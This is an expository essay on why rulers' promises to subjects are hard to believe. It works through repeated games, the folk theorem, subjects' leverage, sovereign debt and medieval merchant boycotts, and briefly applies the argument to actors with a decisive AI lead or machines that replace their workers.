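# Reputation, repeated games and the endgame problem in rulers' promises to subjects

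## A ruler's promise and why it is hard to believe

Rulers promise their subjects that they will repay loans, hold taxes at an agreed level, pay pensions or share the income from an oilfield. No court can force a ruler to keep these promises as it could force a merchant to keep a bargain, so he will keep them only if doing so is still in his interest when the time comes. Economists and political scientists call this the commitment problem. They have proposed two main reasons why a ruler might still keep his word: he expects to deal with the same people again, and he has a reputation to lose. Both reasons depend on what the people he cheats can do to him afterwards, and both weaken once he no longer needs those people, which is the endgame problem.

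A "ruler" here is any monarch, government or company that controls the wealth in question and that nobody can compel to act. The ruler's "subjects" are the people the ruler promises payments, or transfers. Most of the literature concerns kings, parliaments and public debt. The same reasoning would apply to a government or company whose lead in artificial intelligence was so large that it could earn income, govern and defend itself without the cooperation of anyone outside its control.

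A ruler too weak to collect revenue or keep order has little to share and cannot protect what he gives, but one strong enough to do both is also strong enough to break his promise to share. Olson (1993) argues in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that this hurts the ruler too. An autocrat lives off taxes, so he gains when his subjects invest and has every reason to promise that he will never confiscate what they build. But an autocrat by definition can overrule any judge in the country, so his subjects never quite believe him. They invest less than they would under a ruler they trusted, which in the long run lowers his tax receipts. Myerson (2019) finds the same problem among leaders who are still fighting rivals for power. Such a leader needs the active support of many people, who back him because they expect a reward if he wins. Once he has won, he may be able to enjoy power without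 them.

### One round of the game

A small game with made-up numbers illustrates the problem. In each period the subjects move first. They either cooperate (work, pay taxes and obey), at a cost to themselves of c = 10, or withdraw. The ruler sees what they have done and then either pays the transfer he promised, T = 30, or keeps it. He collects 100 if they cooperate and 40 if they withdraw. The 40 might come from mines or ports that his own men can run. The difference of 60, which the ruler loses in any period when the subjects withdraw, is their leverage, L.

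| Subjects | Ruler | Ruler's payoff | Subjects' payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Pays | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Cooperate | Keeps | 100 | −10 | 90 |
| Withdraw | Pays | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Withdraw | Keeps | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The subjects count as a single player for now. Whether a large population can act as one is the problem of collective action, which needs separate treatment.

The argument relies mainly on three terms from game theory. A payoff is a player's gains minus any losses. A strategy is a plan for every situation in which a player might have to act, so the ruler's strategy must specify what he does after cooperation and after withdrawal. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

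We can solve a single round by starting with the ruler's choice, which comes last. If the subjects have cooperated, he gets 70 by paying and 100 by keeping the transfer. If they have withdrawn, he gets 10 by paying and 40 by keeping it. He therefore keeps the transfer in both cases. The subjects can work this out too. Cooperating would leave them with −10 and withdrawing with 0, so they withdraw and the ruler gets 40.

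Both sides would have been better off with a kept promise, the ruler by 30 and the subjects by 20. Any other transfer between 10 and 60 would also benefit both, since it would more than cover the subjects' cost and still leave the ruler better off than withdrawal does. But the ruler moves last, and whatever transfer he has promised, he gains by not paying it. Promising more makes the problem worse, because a ruler who breaks a promise of 50 gains 50 instead of 30.

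The subjects' leverage of 60 is twice the sum at stake, but it does them no good. By the time the ruler decides, they have already worked and he has already collected the 100, so they have nothing left to withhold.

The bargain still fails if the ruler goes first. If he pays the subjects 30 in advance, they end with 20 if they cooperate and 30 if they keep the money and withdraw. They therefore withdraw, leaving him with 10. Because he knows this, he never pays.

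### Threats and promises

A threat, like a promise, is a statement about what one will do later, so it raises the same question of belief. But Schelling (1980) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a promise is costly when it succeeds, while a threat is costly when it fails. A ruler who persuades his subjects with a promise must then come up with 30, whereas one who persuades them with a threat has nothing further to do.

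Suppose the ruler can also respond to a withdrawal by sending soldiers to burn the subjects' crops, which lowers his payoff by 5 and theirs by 40. He announces that he will do so. If the subjects believe him, they cooperate even though they expect no transfer, since −10 is better than −40. He collects 100 and burns nothing. This is an equilibrium by the definition above, because neither side gains by changing its plan alone. But it depends on a threat the ruler would not carry out. If the subjects did withdraw, he would get 40 by leaving the crops alone and only 35 by burning them.

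Game theorists rule out empty threats of this kind with a stricter requirement than equilibrium, called subgame perfection. Each player's plan must remain the best one at every later point in the game, including points that the players do not expect to reach. The ruler's threat does not meet this requirement. His promise to pay 30 does not meet even the requirement for equilibrium, because the players would expect to reach the point where he must pay, and he would gain at once by not paying.

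Schelling noted that a person can try to make a threat believable by staking his reputation on it or by leaving himself no choice but to carry it out. He can try to make a promise believable in the same ways, and the obvious device for doing so is the law.

### Why a contract is not available

If a court fines the ruler 40 for keeping the transfer after the subjects have cooperated, keeping it brings him only 60 and paying it brings him 70, so he pays. The subjects foresee this and cooperate. Because he can be fined, the ruler finishes the round with 70 instead of the 40 he would have had without the court.

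Schelling makes this point about companies. Textbooks list the right to sue and the "right" to be sued among companies' legal privileges. The second is a privilege because it lets a company make promises that others can believe. Without it, the company would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to let his victim go. Both want the victim to be able to promise silence, but they may find no way to make that promise binding.

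A sovereign is in something like the victim's position. Alexander Hamilton, defending the proposed United States Constitution, wrote in *Federalist No 81, The Judiciary Continued*, that it is inherent in sovereignty that no individual can sue the sovereign without its consent. Many states do consent to being sued by their citizens. But if the ruler can withdraw that consent whenever it becomes burdensome, it amounts to another promise, and the subjects have the same reasons to doubt it.

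Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, built a general argument on this gap. The Coase theorem holds that people who can make enforceable contracts at no cost will bargain their way to the outcome with the largest total benefit, whoever held the rights at the start. If it applied to politics, even a greedy ruler would govern efficiently, because he would agree to good policies in return for a share of the gains. Acemoglu objects that the state enforces most contracts, so nobody outside the state can enforce a contract with it.

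His formal model has the same structure as the game above. Citizens decide how much to invest and whether to produce for a market that the ruler can tax or by an inferior method that he cannot reach. Then the ruler sets the tax. A promise to tax only 70 out of 100 is equivalent to a promise to pay back 30. If nobody's later conduct depends on what the ruler does today, he takes everything he can find in the market. The citizens expect this and use the inferior method, so the ruler gets only the income from natural resources, which corresponds to the 40. When Acemoglu lets either side make binding commitments, the waste disappears. Bargaining power then affects how the total is divided but not its size, just as any enforceable transfer between 10 and 60 would yield the full 90.

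Acemoglu shows that a ruler also cannot solve this problem by selling his power to the citizens in return for a pension, even if the deal would leave everyone better off. Once he steps down, the citizens hold power and he can no longer force them to pay, so their promise is no more credible than his was.

### Patience

No court can fine the ruler for breaking a promise, so he can suffer for it only through what happens later. How much he cares about the future depends on his discount factor, δ, the value today of a payoff of 1 that arrives one period from now. It lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient ruler. The standard value here is δ = 0.9, so 100 in the next period is worth 90 now, and 100 in the period after that is worth 81. An income of 1 per period forever, starting now, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The same income stream at 70 per period is therefore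 worth 700 today.

A ruler who may not be in office next year has reason to discount next year's income however patient he is. Acemoglu accounts for this by multiplying the discount factor, δ, by the chance of staying in power. With δ = 0.9 and a one-in-five chance of losing power each period, the ruler's effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and a permanent income of 1 is worth about 3.6 to him instead of 10. In Olson's account, an autocrat who cares only about getting through the next year gains by seizing any asset whose tax yield over that year is less than its full value, which is true of nearly every asset.

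The discount factor matters only when the same players expect to meet again, because a single round has no later payoffs to discount. A family of results called the folk theorem shows how much sufficiently patient players can achieve when they do meet repeatedly.

### A constitutional limit: England after 1688

Besides caring about the future, a ruler can become believable by losing the ability to break his word. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, distinguish between a ruler who sets a precedent of responsible behaviour and one who is bound by rules that leave him no room to violate his commitments. They report very few historical examples of precedent working by itself, and take seventeenth-century England as their case.

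The Stuart kings borrowed heavily and had a poor record of repayment. In 1617 James I raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years, and the lenders did not recover their principal until 1628. The Crown would certainly want to borrow again, which on the simplest view of reputation should have been enough to make it repay. North and Weingast explain such defaults largely by changes in patience. Wars were frequent and increasingly expensive, and a king whose survival was at stake cared much less about whether he could borrow ten years later.

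In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary on new terms. The Crown now needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan or a tax. It lost the courts that had enforced its proclamations, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament began to set aside particular taxes by statute to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. Lenders responded by lending more, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent at the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s.

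These figures are good evidence that lenders came to trust the government more, since heavier borrowing would ordinarily push interest rates up, but they are weaker evidence of why. A new war with France accounts for much of the demand for loans, and the later Stuarts had borrowed over a million pounds before they suspended payment in 1672. In 1693, with most of the new rules in place, the government was still paying 14 percent interest. North and Weingast attribute the later fall in rates to society's growing experience of the new institutions, which suggests that lenders wanted to see the government keep to the rules before they relied on them.

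Unlike an ordinary contract, a constitution has no outside court to enforce it against the parties. North and Weingast insist that it must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each major party must find it worthwhile to comply after the bargain as well as before. They give two reasons why the rules of the English settlement were self-enforcing. Parliament had removed two kings within living memory and could credibly threaten to remove a third. It also controlled new taxes and agreed to give William enough revenue to fight his war, so he gained by staying within the limits.

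Both of these are leverage in the game's sense. The limit on the king held because other people could take away something he needed. North and Weingast also describe cases where this condition lapsed. Medieval kings usually repaid their lenders, but Edward I confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances. A new source of funds raises what the ruler collects when his old lenders withdraw. If the 40 in the game became 90, leverage would fall from 60 to 10, and the ruler would give up more by keeping a promise of 30 than by losing his subjects' cooperation.

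Force can substitute for money in the same way. Parliament defeated Charles I in the 1640s, but North and Weingast judge that it would probably have lost if the English Crown, like the French and Spanish crowns, had had a standing army to put down the first rising.

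## How repetition can enforce a promise, and why it needs the power to punish

Suppose the ruler and his subjects play the same game in every period and never expect to stop. The subjects cooperate until the ruler first fails to pay, then withdraw for good. The ruler still moves last in each period and still gains 30 immediately by keeping the transfer. But the subjects have not yet done the next period's work when he decides, so they can withhold it.

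### The condition for a self-enforcing promise

A ruler who pays T in every period receives 100 − T forever, which is worth (100 − T)/(1 − δ) today. If he keeps the transfer, he gets 100 now and 40 in every later period, which is worth 100 + 40δ/(1 − δ). He therefore pays as long as

(100 − T)/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 40δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives T ≤ 60δ. Since 60 is the subjects' leverage, the general condition is

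T ≤ δL.

Each transfer secures cooperation in the next period. The ruler gives up T now and collects L more in the next period than he otherwise would, a gain worth δL to him today.

With δ = 0.9, the largest transfer the ruler will pay is 54. He will keep his promise of 30, because keeping it is worth 700 to him and breaking it is worth 460. A much less patient ruler would also keep it, since the two options become equal (at 140 each) only when δ falls to 0.5. The subjects take part only if T covers their cost of 10, so any transfer between 10 and 54 is self-enforcing, whereas a court could have enforced any transfer up to 60.

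A ruler may keep a promise even when his hold on power is insecure. If he has a one-in-five chance of losing power each period, his effective discount factor is 0.72, and he will pay up to 43.2. He will stop paying 30 only if that chance rises above about 44 percent. Slow punishment also weakens the promise. If the subjects begin to withdraw n periods after the first missed payment, the condition becomes T ≤ δⁿL. A ruler with no risk of losing power will still pay 30 if the delay is six periods, but not if it is seven.

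### Would the subjects carry out the punishment?

The subjects would want to carry out their threat to withdraw, whereas the ruler would not want to carry out his threat to burn crops. After a breach, the subjects expect the ruler to keep every future transfer, so they would get −10 from working and 0 from withdrawing. The ruler expects them to withdraw whatever he does, so he has no reason to pay. Each side is doing the best it can given what the other will do, which makes the arrangement subgame perfect.

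This way of supporting cooperation comes from *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971). Players cooperate until someone deviates, then play the single-round equilibrium forever. If they are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome they all prefer to that equilibrium.

But permanent withdrawal also hurts the subjects. They give up 20 per period and the ruler gives up 30, so after a breach he can propose that everyone forget the matter, and both sides would gain by agreeing. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that a punishment may be implausible if it hurts the people who impose it. They show that in many games the prospect of renegotiation strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain. If the subjects always agree to forget a breach, the ruler loses nothing by it and has no reason to pay in the first place.

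The subjects can avoid this by demanding compensation before they forgive a breach. Suppose they withdraw after a breach until the ruler has paid them 30 in a period when they have done no work, and then cooperate again. A ruler who breaks his promise and pays the penalty at once receives 100, then 10, then 70 per period, worth 676 in total. Keeping his word is worth 700, so the penalty deters him. Once he has broken his word, paying immediately is worth 640 to him and waiting a period is worth 616, so he pays immediately. The subjects receive 30 in the penalty period instead of the 20 they would get by forgiving him without payment, so they have no reason to waive the penalty.

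### The folk theorem

The folk theorem generalises these calculations. It got its name because game theorists knew a version of it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. It relies on each player's minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the other players can hold him to when he responds as well as he can. The worst the subjects can do to the ruler is withdraw, and his best response is to keep the transfer, so his minmax payoff is 40. The subjects' minmax payoff is 0, because they can always withdraw.

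No player will accept less than his minmax payoff in any equilibrium, since he can secure that much without anyone's help. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, therefore call it his "reservation value". The folk theorem is that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them strictly more than this. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that it holds under subgame perfection for any two-player game. With three or more players, their proof needs a further condition that allows players to reward those who carry out a punishment.

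*Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a study of medieval merchant guilds, applies the theorem to rulers who promised foreign merchants safety. Such a ruler has reason to keep his word if he values the taxes from later visits more than the goods he could seize today. The study finds that the threat of losing one merchant's trade was seldom enough, so merchants formed organisations to retaliate together.

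The theorem shows that kept promises are possible, but it doesn't guarantee that rulers will keep them. As Rasmusen (1992) summarizes it, an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. With δ = 0.99, a transfer of 11, which leaves the subjects with 1 per period, is self-enforcing, and so is a transfer of 59, which leaves them with 49. In another equilibrium, the ruler pays 30 only every second period, and the subjects accept this because the alternative is to get nothing.

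In another equilibrium, nobody ever cooperates. Subjects withdraw because they expect no transfer, and the ruler pays nothing because he expects them to withdraw whatever he does. This remains an equilibrium no matter how patient the players are. Whether a society ends up with kept promises or permanent distrust therefore depends on what each side expects of the other, and not on the payoffs alone. The theorem does not explain those expectations.

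Cooperation can end abruptly as patience declines. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, two players never cooperate if their discount factor is below 0.5, but full cooperation becomes possible at exactly 0.5. The promise of 30 has the same threshold, so a ruler with a discount factor of 0.51 keeps it in full, while one with 0.49 breaks it at the first opportunity. A ruler's past conduct may therefore give his subjects little warning that he will break his promise when a war or a rival makes his position less secure.

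### When leverage falls

The condition T ≤ δL depends on more than the ruler's patience. Suppose he finds other sources of income and protection, so that he collects more than 40 when the subjects withdraw, while his income when they cooperate stays at 100.

| Leverage, L | Ruler's income if subjects withdraw | Upper limit on T at δ = 0.9 | Upper limit on T as δ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 54 | 60 |
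| 40 | 60 | 36 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 18 | 20 |
| 11 | 89 | 9.9 | 11 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At δ = 0.9, the ruler stops honouring the promise of 30 once leverage drops below about 33. At a leverage of 20, even the most patient ruler would break that promise, although this ruler would still keep a smaller one, such as 15. The bargain breaks down completely before leverage reaches zero. At L = 11, cooperation still produces slightly more than it costs, but the ruler will pay at most 9.9 and the subjects need 10.

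At L = 0 the ruler collects 100 whatever the subjects do, so his minmax payoff is 100, which is also the most he can get. The folk theorem covers only outcomes that give him strictly more than his minmax payoff, and here there are none. Any transfer would leave him worse off than never paying, so he pays nothing in every equilibrium, however long he expects to rule.

Subjects can have leverage over a ruler even if he does not need their labour. He may still need soldiers to obey him or officials to collect his taxes, and subjects may also be able to hurt him by doing damage. Suppose the ruler has an income of 100 without their labour, but they can sabotage his mines, which lowers his income by 40 per period and costs them 5. His minmax payoff falls from 100 to 60, and the sabotage works like leverage of 40. He will then pay them up to 36 per period.

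Sabotage also harms the subjects, so the ruler may doubt that they would carry it out. Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for two players shows how to make such a threat credible. The punishment lasts for a fixed number of periods and starts again if anyone fails to do his part. In this example, four periods of sabotage are enough to deter the ruler from keeping a transfer of 30. The subjects are willing to complete them because the payments resume only afterwards. The ruler is therefore beyond punishment only if he does not need his subjects' cooperation and they cannot harm him.

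### Olson's stationary bandit

In the game, subjects plan in advance to punish the ruler by withdrawing, but Olson describes a restraint on rulers that requires no plan. He contrasts a roving bandit, who plunders a place and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who holds a territory and takes his plunder as regular taxes. One of his examples is Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but also used his army to suppress roving bandits. Most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits.

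A stationary bandit takes only part of what his subjects produce because, if he took more, each of them would produce less, even without any agreement to punish him. He forbids others to rob or kill them, since each is a source of revenue. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

This protection is limited. The stationary bandit raises taxes to the rate that brings in the most revenue and leaves his subjects only what it profits him to leave. The protection does not cover payments to people who will never produce anything he can tax.

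Olson also shows that the restraint grows with the ruler's stake in the economy. An autocrat who collects a third of any increase in national income will spend on roads or public order until the last dollar spent adds three dollars to that income. One who collected only a hundredth would demand a hundred dollars of extra output for each dollar spent. A democratic majority has a larger stake than an autocrat with the same tax system, because its members also earn incomes in the market. Suppose the tax rate that maximises revenue is one-third. At that rate the last dollar of tax lowers national income by three dollars, so the autocrat gains a dollar but loses a dollar of revenue from the smaller economy. If the majority earns a third of national income in the market, it loses a further dollar there, so it will choose a lower tax rate.

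A ruler's long time horizon protects his subjects only while their output matters to him. Olson concludes that an autocrat becomes a roving bandit when he has no reason to consider the future output of his society. Olson is thinking of rulers who expect to lose power soon, but a ruler who lives entirely off oil wells or machines also has no reason to consider what his subjects will produce, even if he expects to reign for decades.

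Olson argues that hunter-gatherers had little reason to subjugate another tribe or keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to justify guarding them. He cites a survey of ethnographic accounts in which references to slaves are almost absent for the simplest societies and common for more advanced agricultural ones. Having nothing to offer a conqueror was an advantage for people who could feed themselves, but it would not help people who depended on the ruler's transfers for food.

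Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on an economics blog, objects that Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power instead of revenue. Olson has a partial answer, since he counts military power and international prestige among the things autocrats spend revenue on, and a ruler who wants an army still needs someone to pay for it. The post's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a stationary bandit has so much to lose that he may resist liberalisation for fear that a richer and freer population will overthrow him. In the game, such a ruler would count this danger as an added loss from each transfer. If every 1 he paid also reduced his security by an amount worth 1 to him, the largest transfer he would make at δ = 0.9 would fall from 54 to 27, and he would break his promise of 30.

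### A debtor who can do without his lenders

So far, the ruler has only been able to consume the transfer he withholds. Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, examine what happens if he can invest it. They consider a small country that borrows from competing foreign lenders. The lenders cannot seize its assets or interfere with its trade, so they can only respond to a default by refusing to lend again. Many economists had thought this threat was enough to make governments repay.

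Refusing to lend again to a country that defaults may not be enough to make it repay, as an example with invented numbers shows. Good and bad harvests alternate, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The country borrows 50 in each bad year and repays 55 in the following good year. One good year it defaults, and nobody will lend to it again. It keeps the 55 it owed, deposits 45.45 in a foreign bank and spends the other 9.55. By the next bad year the deposit has grown to 50, the amount the country would have borrowed. It can do the same in every later good year, so even without loans it has the same 50 in bad years as before and an extra 9.55 in good ones.

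Bulow and Rogoff prove a much more general version of this. Their result holds even when harvests are unpredictable, because the country can use the money it owes to buy insurance that it pays for in advance. Whatever the terms of the loan, at some point the country does better by defaulting and insuring itself. Lenders foresee this, so a reputation for repayment cannot support any debt by itself. If lenders can impose direct sanctions, such as obstructing the country's trade, the country can borrow up to the expected value of the damage they could do. A default might also set off a costly trade war, and Bulow and Rogoff count the cost of that war as another direct sanction. They also allow that changing lenders may be costly, in which case reputation can support debt up to that cost.

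They cite historical research in which a poor country's access to credit depended on its volume of trade and national product, but did not seem to depend on its repayment record. This fits their theory, since a country that trades more has more to lose from sanctions. Other evidence fits it less well. Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, cite studies that found lenders and their governments very reluctant to interfere with a defaulter's trade. Yet lending to foreign governments has been profitable on average, and most defaults have ended in renegotiation.

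Kletzer and Wright also dispute Bulow and Rogoff's theory itself. The defaulting country can rely on its deposit or insurance policy only because a court will make the bank or insurer pay. Bulow and Rogoff thus assume that everyone who does business with the debtor can make binding promises, even though the debtor cannot. In Kletzer and Wright's model, a borrower with a fluctuating income deals with several lenders, and no court can make either side pay.

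If the borrower defaults on her first lender, he stops paying her until she makes a payment large enough to give him all the gains from starting again. She may try a second lender, but when that loan came due, the first could offer her a fresh start for less than she owed the second. She would accept, and the second lender would lose his money. He foresees this, so he never lends to her. Kletzer and Wright call this "cheat the cheater" and prove that it can sustain lending without outside enforcement.

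However, their proof also depends on the assumption that the good in their model cannot be stored, so the borrower can provide for a bad year only through somebody else's promise. Bulow and Rogoff note that a country can also stockpile precious metals and foreign currency. A debtor with enough of these reserves does not need to rely on a bank's promise.

### Spending the transfer on replacements

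A ruler is in the defaulting country's position if he can use the withheld transfer to replace his subjects. Suppose that, for a one-off cost of K, he can buy machines that will do all their work from the next period on. If he withholds the transfer and buys the machines now, he gets 100 − K in this period and 100 in every later one. At δ = 0.9 this is worth 1,000 − K, while paying the promised 30 each period leaves him with 700. He therefore breaks the promise if he can finance the machines and they cost less than 300, which is the present value of all the transfers he has promised.

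The subjects' leverage is still 60 on the day the ruler decides, but it will last only until the machines are running. As machines become cheaper, the largest promise he will keep shrinks. If they cost 150, he will pay at most 15 per period, and if they cost less than 100, he will pay less than the subjects' own cost of 10.

Patience now works against the subjects, because the more a ruler cares about the future, the more he values being free of the payments. A ruler with δ = 0.5 would spend up to 60 to escape a promise of 30, while one with δ = 0.9 would spend up to 300 and one with δ = 0.95 up to 600.

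Whether Kletzer and Wright's reply helps the subjects depends on what the ruler replaces them with. Foreign workers or mercenaries would have to trust him to pay them after he had cheated the people before them, and the old subjects could try to win them over. If they came anyway, they could later withdraw their services, so the ruler would have to keep his promises to them. Machines that he owns and can maintain without help are more like gold in a vault, because he can use them without promising anything and nobody can persuade them to stop working.

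## Punishing together: merchants, courtiers and citizens

So far the subjects have acted as one player. Suppose instead that there are a hundred of them and the ruler has promised each 0.3 per period, for the same total of 30. If they all withdraw, he still loses 60. If that leverage divided evenly, each subject's share would be 0.6, and the ruler would pay each of them up to 0.54 under the condition T ≤ δL. But leverage seldom divides evenly. When one miner stays at home, the others can dig most of the ore he would have dug. If his absence costs the ruler only 0.1 per period, the ruler will pay him at most 0.09, and the same is true for each of the other ninety-nine.

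Subjects in this position need collective punishment, in which many people withdraw because the ruler has cheated one or a few of them. This is hard to arrange because people he has not cheated must give something up for those he has cheated.

### One merchant's boycott

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) study this problem among medieval merchants who traded in foreign cities. Each city's ruler promised to protect them, but he could save money by letting mobs rob some of them, or seize their goods himself. Attacking a distant walled port was expensive and risky, so the merchants' main way to punish a ruler was to stay away and deprive him of tolls.

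In their model, the total value of trade rises with the number of merchants until it peaks at the efficient volume. At the peak, one merchant more or less makes almost no difference to the total. Suppose, using invented figures, that x merchants carry on trade worth x(2,000 − x)/10 a year, which peaks at 100,000 with a thousand merchants. The ruler takes a toll of 20 percent and spends half of it on protection, which leaves him 10,000.

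If the ruler leaves one merchant unprotected, he saves 10. That merchant never comes back, but his absence lowers trade by only 0.1 and the ruler's net tolls by 0.01 a year. At δ = 0.9, this loss is worth 0.09 today, so the ruler gains by cheating the merchant. If the merchant persuades nine friends to stay away too, the loss rises to 9, which is still less than 10.

Greif and colleagues prove a general version of this for merchants who each account for a negligible share of trade. At the efficient volume of trade, a boycott by the victims alone cannot keep the ruler honest, however patient he is, and adding a fixed number of friends per victim doesn't change this. Individual boycotts can work when trade is small, because each merchant then matters more, but that means giving up much of the trade.

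If all thousand merchants boycotted the ruler, he would lose 10,000 a year, which has a present value of 90,000. Cheating every one of them for a year would save him at most 10,000, so a complete boycott would easily deter him.

### Boycotts that leak

Merchants sometimes boycotted a ruler together without any formal organisation. Around 1050, the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants, a tariff of 10 percent rather than the 5 percent specified by Islamic law. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he dropped the extra tariff. Greif describes the episode in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, his later version of the argument.

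The Sicilian ruler had made a boycott unusually easy to organise. Because the law set the rate, there was little doubt that he had exceeded it, and he charged the whole group more, so no member still got the old terms. A more careful ruler would cheat some merchants and treat the rest well. In Constantinople, two attacks on the Genoese quarter left other Italian merchants unharmed.

Suppose the ruler in the example cheats 59 of the thousand merchants, which saves him 590, and someone calls a boycott that nobody is forced to join. The other 941 can safely keep trading. With fewer merchants left, losing one more would cost the ruler slightly more than he would save by cheating him, so each merchant's own threat to leave is enough to protect him. If all 941 keep trading, the ruler's net tolls fall by about 35 a year, a loss worth 313 today, so he gains 277 by breaking his promise. Cheating some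 merchants also makes his promises to the others more believable, which gives them a reason to ignore the boycott.

In theory, announcing a boycott could alone be enough to keep merchants away, if every merchant expected the ruler to cheat anyone who came during it. Greif and colleagues doubt this because a ruler desperate for trade would welcome merchants who broke the boycott, and both sides would gain. Farrell and Maskin doubted punishments that hurt the punishers for much the same reason.

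### What a guild could add

A merchant guild could keep its members from breaking a boycott if it could punish them. Guilds often had exclusive trading rights in their home towns, and a member who broke a boycott could lose his share of those rights. Under Flemish regulations of 1240, a merchant from Ypres or Douai who defied the guild could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the others. Genoa strictly enforced its boycott of Tabriz, in Persia. When a merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill on his way to China and came home through Tabriz in 1343, his father had to explain the route to Genoa's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted Tommaso because he had been carrying no merchandise.

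The history of German merchants in Bruges provides a rough before-and-after comparison. In 1280, after years of mistreatment, they and most other foreign merchants moved their trade to Aardenburg, and two years later Bruges agreed to better terms. The city then kept its promises to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but not to the Germans. The German merchants came from many small towns, and their office in Bruges had no power over them at home.

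In 1284, a group of German towns embargoed Norway. When merchants from Bremen refused to take part, the other towns expelled them from all the German trading offices abroad. The Germans boycotted Bruges again from 1307 to 1309, this time without the other foreigners, and Bruges respected the agreements that followed. During another embargo in 1358, Bruges tried to win over Cologne with special privileges. By then the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, was threatening to permanently exclude any member that broke an embargo. Cologne refused the offer, and Bruges settled in 1360.

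This sequence fits the theory well, since Bruges began to keep its promises to the Germans only after they had learned to discipline one another. But even a disciplined boycott did not always make a ruler's promises reliable. The ruler of Tabriz confiscated Genoese goods in 1340, and in 1344 he promised compensation and good treatment if the merchants came back. They did, and many were robbed or killed.

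Greif and colleagues also explain why rulers let foreign merchants organise, and even helped them. A ruler who wanted only to keep tolls high would have preferred to deal with merchants one by one. But if fear kept merchants away, he could gain from giving them the means to punish him, much as a company gains from the "right" to be sued.

Guilds may not have needed to discipline their members to sustain a boycott against a ruler. According to von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, a guild only has to limit its membership and end the boycott once the ruler has compensated the victims. The ruler then gains more by paying compensation and recovering all his trade than by trading with the few merchants who break the boycott. He therefore has no reason to treat those few well, and they stay away because they can foresee this.

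Von der Fehr and Harbord also show that the case against individual boycotts depends on how much the ruler saves by not protecting one merchant. In the example above, he saves 10, the average cost of protection. If he saved only 10 percent of the 0.1 that this merchant adds to total trade, he would gain 0.01 and lose 0.09, and one merchant's boycott would be enough to deter him. The original result still holds for rulers who seize goods outright, as the ruler of Tabriz did.

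### Who paid for the guilds' privileges

Dessí and Ogilvie (2004) raise a stronger challenge in *The Political Economy of Merchant Guilds*. They point out that most guilds were associations of local merchants with privileges from their own ruler. Greif and colleagues' theory cannot explain these guilds, since a ruler strong enough to threaten local merchants could also punish them for a boycott. Foreign guilds usually began as branches of local ones and often relied on support from home, as when the Genoese fleet attacked the ruler of Ceuta after he confiscated Genoese goods in 1231.

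Guilds also endangered merchants, because they fought each other over privileges. Dessí and Ogilvie add in *Social Capital and Collusion*, a longer version of their paper, that most international trading centres had half a dozen rival guilds. If the ruler mistreated only one of them, the others were unlikely to join its boycott.

They argue that rulers supported guilds because guilds made it easier to tax trade. Suppose a town's trade can yield 100 in taxes in a good year and 60 in a bad one, both equally likely, and the ruler cannot tell which kind of year it is. A tax collector can take bribes from merchants and report every year as bad, so the ruler can count on only 60. He would like to sell in advance the right to collect the taxes, but the people willing to collect them are too poor to buy it. A guild can pool its members' money and pay him 20 before the year begins and 60 at the end,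 for a total of 80, the average yield. In return, he gives it a monopoly. The ruler is better off, but consumers pay more in good years and merchants outside the guild can no longer trade.

The evidence that most guilds were local is good reason to doubt that they arose to make rulers' promises to foreigners credible. It is less useful for judging whether the foreign branches later served that purpose, as they seem to have done in Bruges. Greif accepts that the Hansa went on to crush competing merchants once it had secured its members' rights.

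In Dessí and Ogilvie's example, as in the one above, the ruler could take the guild's 20 and then send in a tax collector anyway. Dessí and Ogilvie also rely on repeated dealing to explain why he would not. In both accounts, an organised group can hold the ruler to a promise, but nothing ensures that the promise benefits anyone outside the group.

### Citizens who disagree about what a breach is

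A guild had officers who decided when a ruler had broken his word, but a whole population usually has nobody to do this. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Citizens can restrain a ruler if they resist together, but someone who resists alone achieves little and may suffer for it. They therefore need to agree in advance on which acts they will resist. This is difficult because they have different interests and different views of what the ruler owes them.

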